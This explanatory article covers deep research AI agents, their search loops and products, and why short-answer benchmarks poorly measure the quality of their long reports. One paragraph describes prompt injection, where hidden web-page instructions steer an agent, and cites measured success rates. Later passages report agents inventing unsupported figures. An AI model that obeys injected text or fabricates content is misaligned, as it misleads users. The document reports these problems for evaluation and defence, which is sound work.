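# Deep research systems: why short-answer search benchmarks do not show how good their reports are

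## How a deep research system produces a report

A deep research system is an AI program that searches the web for minutes or hours, then writes a long report with citations in response to a request that many different reports could satisfy. Google added a feature called Deep Research to its Gemini assistant in December 2024, OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025, and several other AI companies now offer something similar. Google's guide for software developers, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, lists market analysis, literature reviews and due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying into a company) among the suggested uses. Companies often advertise these systems with scores on tests in which every question has one short answer. Whether those scores indicate anything about the quality of the reports depends a good deal on how the systems work.

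### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It predicts a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text, and repeats. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Those numbers stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model contains no information about events after training. It also contains little about subjects that the training text barely covered, but it will still write fluently about both.

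An agent is a language model plus a program that carries out the model's commands. The developers list the available tools in the model's input. When the model writes a command, such as a search query, the program runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the first version of its deep research agent, the agent could search, click, scroll, read files, and write and run short Python programs to analyse data or plot graphs.

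Deep research agents use such tools in a loop:

1. The model takes in the request and whatever the run has gathered so far.
2. It writes one or more search queries, and the program returns titles, addresses and short extracts.
3. It selects results to open, and the program returns text from those pages.
4. It writes down what the pages settled and what is still missing.
5. It searches again for the missing parts, or it stops and writes the report.

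Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) described Google's agent similarly in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*. The loop separates deep research from retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique in which a fixed procedure fetches documents and passes them to the model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in the survey *Deep Research*, where a deep research agent plans its own searches and revises the plan as results come in.

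Step 5 is hard because an open request has no natural end point. Developers set outer limits, such as the 60-minute maximum for Google's agent, but within those limits the model's output determines when the search ends. Stopping early can make the results worse. In its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI concluded from an internal set of expert-level tasks that the model did better the more it browsed.

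### One request, from plan to citations

Suppose an official in a mid-sized city asks a deep research system whether to replace the city's 120 diesel buses with hydrogen ones. The city and its figures are invented, but the system works through the same stages as real products.

The agent begins with a plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before it proposes a plan that the user can edit. Google offers developers a similar review step, but it is off by default. A reasonable plan would split the request into questions about bus prices, the cost of fuel and a filling station, winter range, emissions, and other cities' experience. The most likely mistake at this stage is to take the wording too literally. The official asked about hydrogen and diesel, so the plan may leave out battery buses, which any transport consultant would raise. Later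 searches will fill this gap only if a page they find happens to mention battery buses.

The system then turns each part of the plan into a few search queries. The results depend on what people have published. For hydrogen buses, they include many press releases from manufacturers and from cities announcing a purchase. Far fewer people write about a fleet that a city quietly retired, and the city's own depot records are probably not on the web. OpenAI conceded at launch that its agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. Both companies have since given users more control over sources. ChatGPT users can restrict a run to sites they name, and Google's agent can draw on private databases.

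Google estimates that a typical run uses about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens, of which 50 to 70% are cached, meaning that the model has already processed them. That leaves perhaps 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new text, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 per search, which is about two printed pages. On these figures, the agent works mostly from extracts. A single 150-page feasibility study would use up the whole amount, so the agent may well read the study's summary and miss the appendix that lists the breakdowns.

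Reading web pages also carries a security risk. A page can contain hidden instructions, for instance to recommend a particular bus maker, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI tested five such attacks, with text alone and with material that included images. Before OpenAI added safeguards, the highest success rate among the five was about 4% with text alone and 18.5% with images. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5% and 2.6%. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more sophisticated than the ones it tested.

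After gathering its notes, the agent has to put them in order. Some systems write an outline first and fill it in heading by heading, while others decide the order as they write. An outline of "benefits", "costs" and "recommendation" would give the official a tidy document but leave no obvious place for the most important finding, which might be that hydrogen makes sense only if a nearby factory can supply it.

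The model now writes the report, largely from its notes and not from the original pages. If the notes contain no local price for hydrogen, it may make up a plausible one. Google advises developers to prevent this by telling the agent in the request to mark missing figures as unavailable instead of estimating them. The report can also fail to explain why sources disagree. If one city's buses ran well and another's spent half the winter in the workshop, "results have been mixed" is accurate but doesn't tell the official why they differed, which is what the official needs to know. In 2025, OpenAI said its own system often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

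Finally, the model attaches citations to sentences as it writes. Unless the developers add a separate checking step, nothing verifies that a linked page supports the sentence it is attached to. For example, the link after a bus price may lead to an article about hydrogen buses that never mentions a price.

### Limited working memory

The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. The request, the instructions, the search results, the pages and the model's own notes all count towards it. In leading models it is about a million tokens, so 300 sources of 5,000 tokens each, or 1.5 million in total, would not fit. Long inputs also cause problems below the limit, because the model must process them again at each step, which costs money, and because models tend to use details buried in a very long text less reliably.

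Long runs must therefore summarise as they go. Shi and colleagues call this memory management and list it as one of the four basic parts of a deep research system, along with planning, gathering information and writing. The system stores findings, updates them, and discards what it no longer seems to need. Suppose a trial report gives a range of 350 km in summer and 240 km in January with the heating on. If the system notes only "range about 350 km", later steps won't have the winter figure unless the agent opens the page again.

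A deep research system can read more by using several agents. A lead agent splits the request, gives each part to a subagent with its own context window, and combines what the subagents send back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 announced a feature of this kind for GPT-6 Pro, the model for its highest-paying subscribers. Several agents work on parts of a task in parallel, and the user can open each finished part.

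Parallel work is faster, but the parts of a research question are seldom independent. Shi and colleagues discuss the same trade-off in query planning, where splitting a question into parts all at once is efficient, but working in sequence lets the system adjust each search based on earlier results. In the bus example, the emissions depend on how the hydrogen is made, which depends on the supplier. A subagent that starts on emissions before another has identified the supplier will return generic figures. The lead agent also receives only the subagents' summaries, so it may compare one subagent's purchase prices from 2021 with another's from 2026 without any sign that the years differ.

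### The products and what they run on

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan, who could make up to 100 requests a month. The agent ran on a version of o3 optimised for browsing and data analysis. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in text before it answers. OpenAI said the agent took 5 to 30 minutes and drew on hundreds of sources. In April 2025 the company added a cheaper version that ran on a smaller model, o4-mini. ChatGPT switched users to it automatically once they had used up their allowance for the full version, so two people sending the same request could get reports from different models. In February 2026 OpenAI moved the feature to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*.

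By late November 2026, OpenAI no longer tied deep research to a named model. According to its help page, deep research used "the latest models" by default and users could choose an older one. The page gave no run time. GPT-6.2 was then the newest model in ChatGPT, and Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* on 24 November that OpenAI was already rolling it out. It is the most likely model behind deep research at the end of 2026, though OpenAI has not confirmed this on its help page. However, the Pro setting stayed on GPT-6 Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI also extended deep research to ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In those tools, the agent can deliver a spreadsheet or a presentation instead of a report.

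On 11 December 2025, Google released a deep research agent for developers to build into their own software. It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and Haas and Basu Mallick presented it with scores on two short-answer tests, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. Two new agents, both built with Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed on 21 April 2026. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) described the standard agent as faster and cheaper, and Max as suited to background jobs, such as preparing a batch of due diligence reports overnight for analysts. Google expects a Max run to use up to about 160 searches and 900,000 input tokens and to cost $3 to $7, compared with $1 to $3 for a standard run. It says most runs should finish within 20 minutes.

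At the start of November 2026, Google's guide still listed the two April research agents under their April version names, and they were probably still running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The guide's examples used a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to answer follow-up questions about a finished report.

Anthropic's Research feature, added to its Claude assistant in April 2025, uses a lead agent to direct several subagents. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched its Deep Research in February 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI launched its own. The Chinese company Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in September 2025 as an open model that anyone can download and run.

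### Judging what comes out

A run's trace is the full record of its searches, the pages it read and its reasoning. It is usually far longer than the report. A typical run of Google's system produces about 60,000 tokens of output, some 45,000 words, and most of that must be queries, notes and reasoning that the user never reads. Users see a reduced version. In OpenAI's first release, a second, smaller model summarised the agent's reasoning for display, and Google sends developers summaries of the reasoning only on request. ChatGPT now keeps an activity history and a list of sources with each finished report, which helps, but an outsider who wants to know why a report left out battery buses will often have little more than the report to work from.

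To check the report itself, researchers break it into claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. "The buses cost €600,000 each and run 350 km on a tank" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong. Checking claims finds errors but not omissions, so researchers also write a rubric, a list of requirements that a report either meets or does not, often weighted by importance. A rubric for the bus request might give five points for comparing hydrogen with battery buses, three for explaining how the hydrogen is made and one for stating the year of each price.

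A large test can require thousands of such decisions, and experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Developers also use model judges in training. OpenAI trained its first deep research model on browsing tasks, some with a set answer and others more open-ended with a rubric, and a model graded the attempts at both kinds.

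## Finding an answer and writing a report as two different tasks

Researchers use the label "deep research" both for finding one short answer and for writing a long report. *DAGent* (2026), a paper on how agents plan their searches, lists BrowseComp-Plus as one of three "deep research benchmarks", although each of its questions has a single short answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers short-answer tests such as GAIA and BrowseComp along with long reports under the heading "DeepResearch agents". So a company that says its system leads at deep research may mean either task.

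### The same tools, two kinds of output

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two tasks formally and gives both kinds of agent the same three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping.

A deep search agent uses these actions to answer a closed question, meaning one with an agreed answer, so that a grader can mark responses right or wrong. The agent returns an answer, *ŷ*, and the evidence it collected. The run succeeds if *ŷ* matches the reference answer, *y\**, allowing for aliases and differences in format. The evidence does not affect the score, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-researched answer.

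A deep research agent uses the same actions to respond to an open request, *q*. It fills a pool of documents, *D*, and then writes a report from the request and the pool: *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*). Yu and colleagues assess the report on three measures:

- Grounding, *G*(*r*, *D*): whether the documents in the pool support what the report states.
- Consistency, *C*(*r*, *D*): whether the report reconciles its sources where they conflict.
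- Completeness, *U*(*r*, *q*): whether the report does what the user asked.

A good report has to meet all three at once, and the easy ways of improving one tend to make another worse. In the bus example, an agent could ground every sentence by paraphrasing one manufacturer's brochure, but the report would leave out most of what the official wanted to know. It could cover every topic by guessing the missing figures, but the pool would not support those figures.

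In *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two tasks by the kind of request. Test designers can make a closed question harder by chaining lookups, but the parts of an open request have to serve one goal and connect in an argument. The agent also has to settle the scope, because a topic that is too broad can be researched endlessly and one that is too narrow turns into a checklist.

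Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how much these decisions matter. They started from simple factual questions and had GPT-5.5 make them harder in rounds. In each round, the model researched the current question, organised the findings into a graph of research steps, and wrote a harder question that drew on findings it had not yet used. The process ended once the graph had stayed the same for two rounds. The 500 tasks took 14 rounds on average and contain about 105 checkpoints each.

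Each task has three wordings, all graded with the same rubric. The first lists the aspects to analyse, the second is a short everyday question, and the third is only a title. In the scores reprinted in *DRBench Pro* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra got 0.86 with the full wording, 0.67 with the short question and 0.70 with the title. Four other models also did worst on the short question, by 12 to 25 points. The required facts were the same each time, so most of the loss probably comes from the agent having to work out what to look for. Some of it may come from the rubric, which can include points that a sensible reader of the short question would not expect.

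### Deep research as broad search

Shi and colleagues treat finding an answer and writing a report as successive phases of one capability, with search at the core of both. In their comparison, search agents and report-writing agents have the same tools, memory and flexible workflow, but differ in the length of their output and in whether they check a long answer.

Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, go further. They hold that the search is what defines deep research, and that the length of the output does not matter. What counts is fan-out, the number of concepts that the search has to branch into. Their definition has two conditions:

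1. Search intensity. The answer requires a large number of information units, each about a paragraph long. A typical threshold is 20 units found through at least 10 queries.
2. Reasoning intensity. Finding, processing or combining those units takes real thought. As a rough test, an ideal expert who does not already know the answer would need more than ten minutes with a search engine.

A request for the properties of a material in a given paper fails the first condition, and a request for the list of papers accepted at a conference fails the second. Both conditions depend on what is already on the web. Java and colleagues give the example of a request for all Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women, which is research unless someone has already published a page with exactly that list.

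Java and colleagues then split the work into collecting claims and writing them up, and leave the writing as a separate problem. They score a list of claims, each of which may have supporting sub-claims. They do this partly for objectivity. Earlier report benchmarks asked a model judge to rate qualities such as insight and readability, and the researchers doubt that such ratings are reliable.

The LiveDRBench benchmark has 100 questions in eight categories, including materials, datasets, earlier research on an idea, flight incidents and lists of films or books. Many were made by inversion, which starts with a document and a set of facts extracted from it. The document is hidden, and the question asks for the thing that the facts describe. For example, a paper that reports a material's properties becomes a question that lists the properties and asks for the material and the paper. Each description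 was then checked by hand to make sure it fitted only one answer. If it fitted more, the list of correct answers was extended.

A claim gets no credit if it is wrong or if all its sub-claims are wrong. Suppose a system returns four materials. One is right with all its sub-claims correct, one is right with half of them correct, one is right with none correct, and one is wrong. The credits are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so precision, the average credit over the claims returned, is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. If the correct list has five materials, recall is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.33. Java and colleagues also define a strict version that uses the lowest credit instead of the average, which would be zero here.

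They ran the systems in mid-2025, and Gemini's used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of necessary queries comes from Java and colleagues' 2026 conference slides, where a query is necessary if it belongs to the smallest set of searches that would uncover the answer.

| Deep research system | Precision | Recall | F1 | Necessary queries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 66% |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 52% |
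| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 47% |

All three systems missed more correct answers than they gave wrong ones. On the questions that asked for complete lists of films, books and the like, OpenAI's system had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.53. Support for the answers was also weak. On the materials questions, OpenAI's system scored 0.74 for naming the right paper and 0.50 for naming the right material, but only 0.31 for getting both.

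OpenAI's system issued 64 independent queries on average, against 25 for Perplexity's and 24 for Gemini's. But Gemini's system issued slightly more queries that built on earlier results than OpenAI's did. On the dataset questions, Perplexity's system consulted over 40 sources on average, about twice as many as OpenAI's, but scored lower. Java and colleagues conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck. That is plausible, but their evidence is a comparison of four systems that differ in many other ways.

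*TaxoBench* (2026) also supports their emphasis on search. It tests whether agents can find the papers that experts cite on a subject and sort them as the experts did. The best of seven agents, o3, found 21% of the papers, and good writing cannot make up for the ones it missed. In a repeat with three newer agents, the best figure was 25%, but the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered precision.

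The definition's weakness is that its scoring treats the main claims as independent, although a report's argument depends on how they relate. In the bus example, a list of correct prices, ranges and emission figures could score well without connecting any of them to the choice of hydrogen supplier. Scoring against a list of claims also requires someone to know what belongs on it. Even with closed questions, Java and colleagues had to read every system's output and add correct answers that their own list lacked. For an open request, two experts might draw up quite different lists.

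Every question in LiveDRBench has such a list, so a system can do well without writing a paragraph. It therefore tests deep search agents, although its paper describes it as a test of deep research.

### Lists, verdicts and hidden facts

Many real requests fall between the two tasks, most commonly requests for a complete list or table. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these as a third task, in which each fact is easy to find but there are very many to collect. One of its 200 questions asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. In a sample of 100 questions, human testers needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per question.

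Under Yu and colleagues' definitions, this table counts as deep search because a reference answer exists. Under Java and colleagues' definition, it is a doubtful case because it needs very many information units but hardly any reasoning. It seems best to group it with closed questions, because a grader can check every cell. Like a report, though, it requires the agent to find everything that belongs in the output.

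The scoring rule has a very large effect. Wong and colleagues count a table as a success only if it is perfect. The best setup, a team of agents running on o3, produced a perfect table in 5.1% of attempts, although its F1 score for individual cells was 57%. Single human testers, who could use any tools, including AI assistants, produced perfect tables 20% of the time and scored 82% on cells. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of getting each cell of the concert table right, independently of the others, it would still produce a perfect table only about 7% of the time. A near-zero success rate on such tasks is therefore little evidence of whether the tables would be useful.

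*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 prompts designed around shorter lists. One asks for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The agent has to gather candidates from several places, recognise when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when the list is complete. That decision is the hardest part, because the agent may fail to find another country even if one exists. The best agent returned exactly the right answer for about two-thirds of the prompts. Success is much rarer when collecting many items also requires long chains of reasoning, and the average success rate in *DeepWideSearch* (2025) was 2.39%.

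So list questions test only part of what a report needs, which is finding all the items once someone else has defined what counts as one. A system built for reports may even do badly on list questions because of the format of its answers. Wong and colleagues meant to include dedicated deep research products in their test but dropped them because the products often returned a long report with several tables instead of the one table requested. Java and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini's system and extracted its answers by hand.

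Yes-or-no questions can be harder than lists to classify as either finding an answer or writing a report. Tu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Search*, give the example of whether a policy has improved a city's air quality. The answer is one word, but it depends on the period, the pollutants and the comparison that the researcher chooses. If a benchmark checks only that word, a system that guesses will be right about half the time. Java and colleagues' scoring avoids rewarding such guesses, since an answer with no correct support earns nothing. However, someone must first decide which supporting claims to require, and therefore which period and comparison to use.

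Tu and colleagues want a separate category for such questions, where the aim is a correct conclusion with enough evidence behind it. They associate deep research with broad coverage and a readable narrative. The distinction is useful for designing search engines, but existing report benchmarks already contain requests of this type. One request in DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 open requests, is for evidence for or against the hypothesis that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have significant, measurable effects on its region. The user wants to see the evidence weighed, so these questions belong with reports even when the conclusion is a single word.

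The third case is a long report that depends on one hidden fact. Suppose the only plant that could supply the city's hydrogen is due to close next year, and the closure is mentioned only on page 40 of a regional planning document. If the agent never opens that document, the report can still be well grounded and consistent, because Yu and colleagues' first two measures compare it only with the pool of material the agent collected. The completeness measure might reveal the gap, but only if the judge already knows about the closure. Averaging over claims would hardly lower the score, because a report with 29 of 30 expected claims has a recall of 97% unless the scorer gives the missing claim a heavy weight. The strict version would give the report zero, but it would also give zero to a report that lacked only a bus price.

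### Errors in the traces

Yu and colleagues also examined the traces of both kinds of agent to see how they fail. They first read a sample of traces to define categories of error. GPT-5 then judged which errors occurred in each run.

The search half used two models, GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B, in the same agent program with search and fetch tools. The questions came from four short-answer benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, the text-only part of GAIA, and the Chinese set XBench-DS. The table gives the share of runs the judge considered error-free, the share with the right final answer, and the number of runs with each of three common errors.

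| Benchmark (questions) | Model | Error-free | Right answer | Stopped early | Skimmed | Poor queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (100) | MiroThinker-30B | 17% | 17% | 4 | 17 | 47 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 14% | 15% | 20 | 20 | 41 |
| BrowseComp-zh (100) | MiroThinker-30B | 45% | 42% | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 27% | 29% | 38 | 14 | 20 |
| GAIA, text only (103) | MiroThinker-30B | 62% | 63% | 12 | 5 | 3 |
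| | GPT-5-mini | 51% | 56% | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| XBench-DS (100) | MiroThinker-30B | 72% | 73% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 19% | 41% | 75 | 0 | 3 |

Skimming means relying on the extracts in the search results without opening the pages. Poor queries are vague, irrelevant, or repeated after they have failed. GPT-5-mini stopped early in 174 of its 403 runs. MiroThinker-30B did so in only 18, but it searched badly on the two BrowseComp sets, and in 50 runs it overlooked evidence it had already retrieved.

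In seven of the eight rows, the percentage of error-free runs is within five points of the percentage of right answers. Yu and colleagues take this match as confirmation that their categories are valid, but the judge's instructions included the correct answer and asked whether the agent had retrieved the information that matched it, so "error-free" may mean little more than "correct". The error labels have a similar problem, since a judge who knows that an agent answered wrongly can nearly always say that it stopped too early. In the eighth row, GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS, at least 22 right answers came from runs that the judge faulted, perhaps because the model answered from memory or on thin evidence.

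A separate count of mechanical errors, such as typing a web address into the search tool or running into a page that blocks robots, covered only MiroThinker-30B. On GAIA, 72% of its steps contained such an error, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps contained one, but it answered just 17% of the questions correctly. The agent could evidently recover from these errors, and the difficulty of the questions affected its accuracy far more.

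For reports, Yu and colleagues gave the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench to two agent programs, open-deep-research running on GPT-5 and step-deep-research running on the model Step-3.5-Flash. The judge looked for three types of error, and a report could contain more than one.

| Judge's finding (out of 100 reports) | open-deep-research | step-deep-research |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
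| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Invented content | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored conflicts between sources or leaned on one source | 10 | 23 |

Drifting includes losing track of the user's constraints and formatting instructions as the notes pile up. Invention occurs when the model runs out of material before it finishes the outline and fills the remaining sections with claims that nothing it retrieved supports. Both errors differ from those in the search runs, where the agents mostly failed to find the evidence.

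The report on the airport request stayed on topic but had both of the other errors. It gave $153 million as the direct spending linked to one airport without mentioning that a search result had shown $295 million. It quoted two ratios of jobs to departing seats, 0.0114 and 0.005, then estimated 1,560 jobs for 500,000 seats, which fits neither ratio. It also took exact figures from documents that the agent had failed to open.

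These results have several limits. The two programs ran on different models, so it is unclear whether the program or the model caused the drifting or the inventing. None of the four models was among the strongest available by late 2026. GPT-5 was the only judge, and it had also written reports for one side of the comparison. Yu and colleagues do not report how often its labels agreed with a human reader's. No system attempted both kinds of task, so differences between models could partly explain the contrast between search errors and report errors.

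Their list of report errors also has no entry for evidence that the agent never found, which is how the hidden-fact report would fail. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies failures differently. Its categories include misunderstanding the request and failing to integrate or verify information, and it treats retrieval as a loop that can break at any point between finding a page and checking what it says. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the individual actions and claims in the traces of six deep research agents handling requests chosen to provoke errors. They found reliability problems in all six and attributed many of them to early mistakes that later steps treated as fact.

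## What GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp measure

Companies that sell deep research systems advertise them mainly with three short-answer benchmarks: GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and BrowseComp. Google adds a fourth, DeepSearchQA, which its own researchers built. All four consist of closed questions, so a program or a model judge can grade many answers cheaply. They differ a good deal in what an agent has to do to answer correctly, and searching is only a small part of answering HLE questions.

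### GAIA: errands with several steps

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general-purpose assistants on tasks that people find simple but tedious. Language models were already doing well on professional exams in law and medicine, and the researchers thought that even harder exams would miss what the models could not do. They also saw no good way to grade long, open-ended output, because people cannot easily check a whole book or a specialist proof, and model judges have their own biases. So every GAIA answer is a number, a few words or a short list, and a program checks that it matches the reference answer almost exactly, after adjusting for differences in format.

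GAIA has 466 questions. The researchers wrote the first ones and paid annotators to write more, starting from sources that were unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia, or from a file attached to the question. Two more annotators then answered each question independently. About 68% of the questions passed this check unchanged, and the researchers corrected or dropped the rest. Writing and checking each question took about two hours.

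Level 1 questions need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions have no upper limit. One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. It asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and how many minutes that was. To answer it, an agent has to:

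1. Find the picture in NASA's archive.
2. Identify the astronaut who appears smaller.
3. Find out which group that astronaut belonged to and list its members.
4. Look up each member's total time in space and remove those who have none.
5. Choose the shortest time, convert it to minutes and write the answer in the required format.

The answer is "White; 5876", with the time in minutes. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will answer only about 59% of such questions correctly.

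The annotators who checked GAIA's questions answered 92% of them correctly, taking about 6 minutes on the simplest and 17 on the most complex. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 15% with tools researchers chose by hand for each question.

Not every GAIA question requires the web. Some come with a spreadsheet, an image or an audio file to analyse, and a few are self-contained puzzles. Even without tools, GPT-4 solved some of the questions that annotators had browsed the web to answer, mostly because it had memorised the facts needed to reach the answer.

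Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that they grade only the final answer to each GAIA question, not the steps that led to it. All the questions are in English, and many rely on English web pages. Some sound unnatural because they include extra details to rule out a second answer. A real user would ask a vaguer question, and a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or picking the most trustworthy one. The researchers left evaluating such responses for future work because they are hard to grade.

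In the bus example, a GAIA-style question might be how many hydrogen buses a named city listed in its 2025 transport report. The question's writer has already decided which city, document and figure matter, and those decisions are much of what the official needs help with.

### Humanity's Last Exam: expert knowledge

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) because leading models were scoring above 90% on older academic tests. They wanted it to be the last exam of this type that would still be hard. Its 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects and come from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered contributors $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, the rest require a short exact answer, and around 14% of all questions include an image.

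Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to test their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, which experts then reviewed in two rounds. For the published results, o3-mini compared each model's final answer with the reference answer.

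This filter kept scores low by design. GPT-4o and o1, which were used to filter the questions, scored 2.7% and 8.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were not, scored 8.5% and 13.4%.

One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam shows a chain-like molecule with seven double bonds folding up into a compound with several rings, endiandric acid B methyl ester, and asks what kind of ring-forming reaction happens at each of the three steps. A chemist who knows a standard rule of organic chemistry can answer by counting electrons, without looking anything up. Under that rule, the ends of the chain rotate in the same direction when eight electrons take part in a heated reaction of this type, and in opposite directions when six do. Eight take part in the first step and six in the second, so the first is an eight-electron closure with matching rotation and the second is a six-electron closure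 with opposite rotation. The third step joins a four-electron piece to a two-electron piece, which makes it a [4+2] addition.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues required questions that a simple search could not answer. After the first release, they inspected by hand any question that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

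Comparing scores with and without tools shows how much searching still matters. R&D World (2026) collected figures from the laboratories' own reports, and the website Tabbit summarised those on Anthropic's release page for Claude Fable 5.1. All the models in the table except GPT-5.5 are Anthropic's.

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
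| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

Without opening a web page, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 94% of the score it got with tools on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The gain from tools also tends to shrink as models improve, probably because stronger models already know more of what a weaker one would have to look up. These gains overstate how much search helps, because models could also run code in at least some of these tests. HLE therefore mostly measures what a model knows and how well it reasons, so it is a poor test of searching.

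The early jump in HLE scores is hard to interpret. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% in February 2025, about twice the 13.0% of the best earlier model in OpenAI's launch table. But the agent used a new model as well as browsing and Python, and the table did not include the new model without tools, so some of the gain may have had nothing to do with research.

Phan and colleagues do not give a human score, and one would be hard to define, since nobody is an expert in all 100 subjects. They banned open-ended questions and questions with subjective answers, and they wrote that a high score alone would not suggest that a system could do research independently. They also thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. Google's agent came close, reaching 46.4% that December.

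### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

OpenAI's BrowseComp, also from 2025, tests search much more directly. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of its deep research agent could not solve them.

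The trainers started with the answer to each question, such as a person's name or a paper's title, and described it through several clues. Each clue fits many things, but together they should fit only one. One of OpenAI's sample questions asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, is known for his humour, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a television show between the 1960s and the 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man.

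Checking this answer takes a few minutes. A page about the character's origins mentions the ascetics, and an episode guide gives the dates and the number of episodes. Finding the answer from the clues is much harder, because no database sorts characters by who helped them, and a search for characters who talk to the audience mostly returns more famous ones. A sensible agent would start with the clue that leaves the fewest candidates, perhaps the show's dates and short run, and then test each candidate against the other clues.

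People do badly on BrowseComp. OpenAI asked trainers to attempt questions that other trainers had written, without help from an AI assistant, and let them give up after two hours. They gave up on about 71% of the 1,255 questions. The answers they did submit matched the reference 86% of the time, so they got about 25% of all the questions right. An agent that scores 90% is therefore answering many questions that the trainers gave up on.

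A candidate that fits every clue in a BrowseComp question is almost certainly the answer, so the agent can stop searching once it finds one. Most research has no such clear stopping point; in the bus example, no page could show that the agent had read enough about winter range. OpenAI acknowledged that BrowseComp leaves out two features of real requests, long answers and ambiguity. It also noted that a trainer working backwards from an answer cannot rule out every other candidate, so a question may have a second valid answer that the grader will mark wrong.

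Running an agent on more than a thousand such questions is expensive, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a version with only 120 questions, half for developing an agent and half for testing it. Each of the 60 test questions is worth 1.7 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

### DeepSearchQA: complete lists

Gupta and colleagues at Google built DeepSearchQA because they thought single-answer tests reward agents for finding one item and stopping. Most prompts ask for a list, but some have a single answer. The prompts cover 17 fields and usually name a year or a fixed source so the answer does not change. Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the original answer, and the team compared the results, corrected mistakes and discarded ambiguous prompts.

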